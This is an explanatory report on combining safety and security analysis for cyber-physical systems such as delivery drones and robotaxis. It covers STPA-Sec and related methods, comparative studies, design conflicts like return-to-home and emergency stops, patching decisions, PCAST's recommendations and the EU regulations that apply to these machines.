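Hazard analysis deals mainly with harm that nobody intends. Engineers list the losses they want to avoid, the dangerous states that could cause them and the faults that lead to those states. They then rate each fault by its severity and likelihood. In one common method, failure mode and effect analysis, they go through the components one at a time and work out how each could fail.

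Threat analysis starts with a person who wants to cause harm. Engineers list what is worth attacking, how an intruder could get in and what the intruder could do once inside. Many use STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have).

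Safety and security analyses can rate the same event very differently. A safety engineer may accept the tiny chance that a drone's lidar and barometer independently give a false altitude on the same flight. A security engineer sees that one malicious update could falsify both whenever the attacker chooses, but may not know that a false altitude stops the propellers. If the two engineers don't share what they know, each can write a reasonable analysis that misses a way for an attacker to crash the drone.

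### Methods that join the two

*An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis of In-vehicle Diagnostic and Software* (2020) sorts the joint methods into two classes. Component-based methods, such as FMVEA, add attacks to the list of ways each part can fail. System-based methods start with the whole system and focus on how its parts interact. They include STPA-Sec and CHASSIS, which uses written misuse scenarios.

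STPA-Sec extends STPA, a safety method that treats accidents as a problem of control. A command can be unsafe in a particular situation even if no component has failed, as when the MK30's software stopped its propellers in mid-air. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, describe four main steps:

1. Name the losses that are unacceptable, such as an injured bystander.
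2. Name the dangerous states that could lead to them, such as motors that stop in flight.
3. Draw who or what controls each part and what feedback comes back, then find the commands that could be unsafe.
4. Find the possible causes of each unsafe command, including attacks.

For the command "stop the propellers", the last two steps might give:

| How the command goes wrong | When that is dangerous | Accidental cause | Malicious cause |
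|---|---|---|---|
| The software gives it wrongly | The drone is in the air | An update produces a false altitude | Someone spoofs the lidar |
| The software never gives it | A worker reaches for a landed drone | Mud covers the landing sensor | An intruder blocks the command |
| It comes too early | The drone is a metre up | The lidar takes tall grass for the ground | An intruder alters the terrain map |
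| It comes too late | The drone has tipped over | The processor is overloaded | A flood of messages delays it |

In the first row, one rule deals with both causes. The software may stop the propellers only when two independent sensors agree that the drone is on the ground. The safety team can write that rule, but it needs the security team to keep the two sensors independent.

The method is slow because the analyst has to go through combinations of circumstances. If a command depends on five variables with three possible values each, there are 3⁵ = 243 situations. Checking each situation for four kinds of wrong command gives 972 entries for that one command.

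### Studies that compare the methods

*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied three joint methods to the same test case, a three-metre, 257-kilogram model of a cargo ship that people still operated remotely. FMVEA seemed the quickest but mostly found failures of single components. STPA with STPA-Sec found more dangers that arise between parts, such as someone setting a route before the dock has cleared the boat to leave. CHASSIS found problems with the order of operations, such as an operator skipping a safety procedure while commands are arriving late. Finding these extra problems took longer, and just drawing the control structure for STPA took 30 hours.

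The team used the methods one after another, starting with FMVEA. They knew the boat better each time, which may explain some of the later methods' success.

In the 2019 study, members of the same team looked for threats that STPA-Sec had missed on this boat. A data-flow diagram, which shows where information enters, moves and is stored, revealed five, mostly cases of missing encryption. Misuse cases revealed two, and the other three techniques revealed two between them. STPA-Sec missed these threats because it follows the control loops, and some data has no obvious role in control.

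Torkildson and colleagues also concluded that analysing security before safety finds more safety risks than the usual order, but the evidence for this is weak. Unlike the earlier safety-first analysis, the security-first one used the data-flow diagram, which may account for the whole difference. The additional findings they list are also needs for encrypted communication rather than new physical hazards, such as another kind of collision.

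*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) comes closest to comparing joint and separate analysis. It compares STPA-Sec with two security methods, finds that STPA-Sec lacks a threat model, and recommends using the threats that STRIDE identifies as input to STPA-Sec. *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* compares two joint methods on a conceptual autonomous ship and notes that few such studies exist.

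None of these studies compared separate safety and security teams with joint teams working on the same system for the same number of hours. That experiment would be fairly easy to run on a drone with planted faults, including some that cross between its physical and virtual parts. Without it, the case for joint analysis rests on examples and on the reasonable argument that someone has to check where the two parts connect.

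Torkildson and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Eames and Moffett, who objected to merging the analyses because they thought a unified approach could reduce developers' understanding of the system and hide the conflicts it was meant to resolve. For example, a single risk score for an emergency stop would hide the conflict between safety engineers, who want it to be easy to use, and security engineers, who want it to be hard to use.

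A middle course is to keep two expert teams and write down what each needs from the other. Bagchi and colleagues describe a way to do this, the assume-guarantee contract, which states what a part will do and under what conditions. NASA uses such contracts for the software that manages its planned Lunar Gateway station. On the drone, the navigation team might guarantee a position accurate to within five metres, assuming that no more than one sensor is corrupted. The security team then has to guarantee that assumption, and if it can't, both teams know which guarantee has failed.

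### The delivery drone, hazard by hazard

The table takes one example of each hazard. The shared weakness is something that could defeat the physical and the virtual protection together.

| Hazard | Physical protection | Virtual protection | Shared weakness | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber-attack**: an intruder sends a malicious update | A fallback controller on its own chip | Drones accept only signed updates | One signing key covers both chips | A red team signs a harmless update with the real key and sees whether both chips install it |
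| **Physical attack**: thieves break into the depot | Fences and electronic locks | Cameras that alert the operations centre | One power supply runs both | Staff cut the power during a staged break-in |
| **Misuse**: a packer overloads a drone | A scale that blocks take-off | Software that compares motor effort with the permitted weight | Both read the limit from one settings file | A tester enters 50 pounds instead of 5, then loads a 7-pound parcel on a tethered drone |
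| **Accident or disaster**: a storm cuts the power | Spare landing sites with batteries | Software that sends drones to those sites | Both need phone masts that are losing power | Staff switch off the mobile link and grid power for a day |

Each test targets something the protections share. The scale and the motor check would both pass if tested separately, because each works correctly with the limit it has been given. Most of the remedies are cheap: a second key held by a different person, a battery for the cameras, a weight limit fixed in the scale, and a list of landing sites stored on the drone.

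### Finding what the table leaves out

Four examples can't cover every danger, so designers need a way to look for the rest. In *SoK*, Bulusu (2025) classifies each disturbance by origin, layer and effect:

- **Origin**: unintentional, adversarial, or "control-semantic", which means that the software's picture of the machine no longer matches the machine.
- **Layer**: the physical process, sensors, estimator, controller, firmware or network.
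- **Effect**: wrong values, wrong timing, or a wrong model of how the machine behaves.

This gives 3 × 6 × 3 = 54 combinations. The malicious update is adversarial, in the firmware, and changes values. The overloaded drone is control-semantic, in the physical process, and makes the model wrong. Most of the other combinations are empty, and going through them suggests dangers that are easy to overlook.

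One empty box is an adversarial change to the physical process. Someone could hang a weight on a drone while it waits at an unattended landing site. The depot's scale would not register the weight, and every signature on the software would still be valid. Repeating the motor-effort check after each landing would probably catch it. Another empty box is an adversarial change to timing on the network. If an intruder delays the drone's video by five seconds, a remote assistant could approve a landing spot that a child has since walked onto. The drone should reject any approval based on an old image.

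Bulusu's map of the research has similar gaps. It shows many studies of attacks that falsify sensor values, fewer on timing, and very few on deliberate changes to the physical process. The map reflects one author's judgement of selected systems, so it shows where researchers have focused rather than which attacks are most dangerous. Bad orders from authorised people and fires in data centres also don't fit naturally into the classification. A company should use it together with the list of four hazards, which covers both.

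Adding protections everywhere would create new problems. Bulusu points out that a robust controller can mask a failing sensor until the fault has spread, that monitors add delay to a control loop, and that a detector that keeps learning may start to classify slow, malicious drift as normal.

### Where protections conflict

Some conflicts are more direct, because a measure that improves safety weakens security or the reverse. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a method by Pereira and colleagues that automatically checks pairs of safety and security constraints for conflicts. Automation helps because 40 safety constraints and 60 security constraints make 2,400 pairs. People still have to decide what to do about the conflicts the method finds.

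Return-to-home is a common response when a drone loses its radio link. The drone flies back to its launch point using satellite navigation, but someone who jammed the link may also be able to spoof the navigation signals. If the false signals make the drone calculate its position as 500 metres east of its true position, it will fly to a place 500 metres west of the launch point, where a thief can collect it.

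The drone should therefore fly home only if an independent source, such as a camera that recognises the ground, confirms its position. Otherwise it should land at the nearest surveyed site. It can reach that site on its motion sensors alone only if the site is close, because their position error grows quickly.

An emergency stop for the whole fleet protects people when an update goes wrong, but an intruder who gained control of it could deliberately cause a stoppage like the one in Wuhan. Requiring a password would help keep intruders out, but the delay could be fatal in an emergency, since a car at 15 m/s travels 150 metres during a ten-second login.

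The best solution is probably two kinds of stop. A button on each vehicle stops that vehicle immediately, with no login, and anyone who abuses it can stop only one vehicle at a time. A fleet-wide command needs approval from two people, and it makes vehicles pull over or land instead of cutting their power. Restarting can be slower than stopping. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends requiring a person's approval to restore a service, and automating physical responses that are too fast for people.

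Locks keep attackers away from passengers and batteries, but they also keep firefighters out. In buildings, exit doors that open from the inside but stay locked from the outside solve part of this problem, and a depot can use them too. In a robotaxi, passengers need a mechanical handle that works without power, and the doors should unlock after a serious crash or a fire. The trigger has to be something an attacker can't easily fake, such as a deceleration far greater than a punch or kick can produce. Rescuers can also carry a physical key, if the car logs its use and the company can replace a stolen one.

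Urgent patches complicate safety certification because the certificate applies to the software that the assessors examined. The 2019 co-assurance paper says it is unclear how to account for new information about threats without re-evaluating the whole system. Skipping the re-evaluation is also dangerous because updates can cause accidents, as one did when it brought down the two drones at Pendleton.

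A rough calculation can help operators decide whether to install a security patch before it has been fully assessed. Suppose a newly discovered flaw has a 0.1% chance of being exploited each day and a full assessment of the patch takes 60 days. The chance of an attack during the wait is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 5.8%. If the unassessed patch has a 1% chance of causing a serious fault, installing it at once is better unless the fault would do more than about six times as much harm as the attack. The fault might do that much harm, because a bad patch can bring down every drone that installs it.

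Designers can make this choice easier in advance. If the radio software runs in its own partition, as in DARPA's helicopter, a patch to it leaves the flight controls unchanged, so the assessors have much less to re-examine. The company can also switch off the vulnerable feature while it waits, or install the patch on a few drones first.

### What the US science advisers recommended

In 2024, PCAST made four groups of recommendations: set performance goals, coordinate research, strengthen the government agencies responsible for each sector, and hold company boards and executives to account. The main problem it found was a lack of useful measurement. Many companies go through hundreds of assessments and audits, but most of the results describe past events, and few reach the people who decide budgets.

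PCAST proposed ten "leading indicators" that would show how well prepared an organisation is. Several would suit a drone company:

- The time needed to rebuild the whole service from nothing, which is a harder test than restoring a backup.
- How much of the service works without the internet, in a test of at least 24 hours.
- How much staff can do by hand when the automation fails, and how often they practise it.
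- How much of an important protection depends on a single control.
- Which suppliers could stop the whole sector if they failed.

It also wanted red teams to attack several points at once, by both physical and cyber means.

Another of its suggestions is to work on faster repair as well as rarer failure. The share of time a system is available is:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time)

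If a system runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes ten hours to repair, it is available 99.0% of the time. Either doubling the time between failures or halving the repair time raises this to 99.5%. PCAST argues that faster repair is often the better option in complex systems. Rehearsing a repair also helps with failures that nobody predicted. But faster repair doesn't undo the harm when a drone falls on someone, so the argument applies more to lost service than to safety.

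The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) is less hopeful about measurement. It states that no existing metric is good enough to predict or verify a system's security, and that compliance checks are usually a poor substitute for engineered resilience. The two positions are compatible for indicators that a company can test directly, such as how long a rebuild takes. But a good score on the ten indicators would not prove that a clever intruder is unlikely to succeed, because nobody can measure that likelihood.

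The US government followed some of this advice and acted against other parts. In April 2024, President Biden signed a memorandum that confirmed the cybersecurity agency CISA as national coordinator for critical infrastructure and called for a list of the most important organisations, both of which PCAST had wanted. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major incidents. PCAST had wanted to strengthen the board. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) called for the government to restore CISA's staff and funding.

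FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) tracks the recommendations of an earlier body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. According to its summary, the government had fully implemented about 35% of the commission's 82 original recommendations, down from 48% a year before. Because PCAST did not make these recommendations, the figures show only the general direction of US policy.

### What the 2026 survey found missing

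Bagchi and colleagues found that earlier surveys of the field were too narrow. Some covered control theory, others network attacks or ways to measure resilience, and most neglected human users and the shortage of data on failures. They also note that different companies own different parts of a system and their interests only partly align, a practical obstacle that better engineering can't remove. A phone company, for instance, gains little from keeping a mast powered for someone else's drones.

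The survey recommends tests with high coverage of combinations of physical and virtual conditions. Its goals for the next two to three years include better onboard checks that a path to safety always exists, and explanations quick enough for an operator to approve a risky recovery during a failure. Goals for five years or more include controllers that can rewrite their own logic after physical or virtual damage and prove the new logic safe, and models of infrastructure that include the owners' incentives as well as the equipment.

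The survey appeared in April 2026, so the first of these goals are due in 2028 or 2029, and it is too early to judge progress. Most of the goals concern software, models and networks. Meeting them would not have shortened the wait on Waymo's hotline, because the hotline needed more people to answer calls.

### What the rules require

European law divides the work between several instruments. The dates below come from the laws as adopted.

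| Law | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive | Physical and other non-cyber threats to essential services | National laws were due in October 2024, and governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify critical entities |
| NIS2 Directive | Network and information security in listed sectors | National laws were due in October 2024 |
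| Cyber Resilience Act | Products with digital elements | Makers have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026; most other duties start on 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Machines, including many robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI | Original dates were August 2026 and, for AI in regulated products, August 2027 |

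The dates in the last row may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a developer should check the amended text before relying on the original dates. For each of the two directives, the Commission opened proceedings against more than 20 member states that missed the 2024 deadline. Under CER, an organisation's duties begin ten months after its government notifies it, so many organisations will not have to act until 2027.

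The EU designed CER, its directive on critical infrastructure, and NIS2, its cybersecurity directive, as a pair, but NIS2 also covers some physical security. It requires organisations to protect the physical surroundings of their computers. CER lists digital infrastructure among its 11 sectors but exempts it from most of the duties, because NIS2 covers it. A drone strike on a European data centre would therefore fall mainly under NIS2. A medium-sized drone delivery company would probably come under NIS2 as a courier, but it would have CER duties only if its government designated it as critical. Without that designation, the law would set a minimum standard for the company's passwords but might not set one for its fences.

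The product laws leave out some of the most relevant machines. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars that have EU type approval and aircraft certified under EU aviation law. The Machinery Regulation excludes cars and aircraft too. Article 15 does not apply directly to either, although EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account in future vehicle and aviation rules. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and a UN regulation also covers cybersecurity in cars.

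Where they apply, two of these laws combine the two sets of protections well. The Machinery Regulation makes security part of safety by requiring control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard. Article 15 of the AI Act deals with faults and attacks together, mentioning backup plans as well as poisoned training data and inputs designed to deceive a model. Sharma and Pursiainen add that the Act's oversight rules can include built-in limits that the system cannot override, much like a Simplex monitor. The Cyber Resilience Act helps with the patching conflict by requiring manufacturers to issue security updates separately from new features where technically feasible.

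The main international standards for cars each cover a different cause of failure. ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers foreseeable misuse and systems that work as designed but not well enough. ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, covers cybersecurity. If a car's camera misses a pedestrian because a chip failed, ISO 26262 applies. If low sun dazzled a working camera, ISO 21448 applies, and if an intruder altered the software, ISO/SAE 21434 applies.

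The pedestrian is in the same danger whatever the cause, and the car may be unable to identify it. None of the three standards clearly covers someone throwing a jacket over the camera. The standards are voluntary, though carmakers use them as evidence for regulators. A company can satisfy all three without testing two causes together.

### One regime or several

The argument for a single combined regime is strongest where harm crosses between the physical and virtual parts. One regulator could require the tests in the drone table, and no hazard would go uncovered because it fell outside both laws. Companies would also have less paperwork. Under separate laws, an attack through a product flaw might require the operator to send a warning within 24 hours under NIS2 and the maker to send another under the Cyber Resilience Act. CER could require a third if the attack disrupted an essential service.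 A single authority can also act quickly across an industry, as China did when it paused new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan stoppage.

One argument against merging the safety and security regulators is that the two kinds of work need different knowledge and move at different speeds. A crash-test engineer may use the same method for ten years, while a security team may have to respond to a new flaw the same afternoon. One side's habits could dominate a merged regulator, a danger Eames and Moffett saw in merged analyses. PCAST argues that a varied patchwork of systems and services can add resilience if it is well designed. The same may be true of regulators, since a mistake by one of several authorities affects fewer machines.

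Merging everything would also take years, and several of the European laws have barely begun to apply. It seems better to keep the specialist rules and connect them in three ways. Companies could report each incident once, through a shared portal, as the Commission proposed in 2025 for several laws including CER and NIS2. Regulators could require at least one test a year that combines a physical failure with a cyber-attack. And every operator could name one person who decides when safety and security conflict, with the authority to ground the fleet before the two teams agree.
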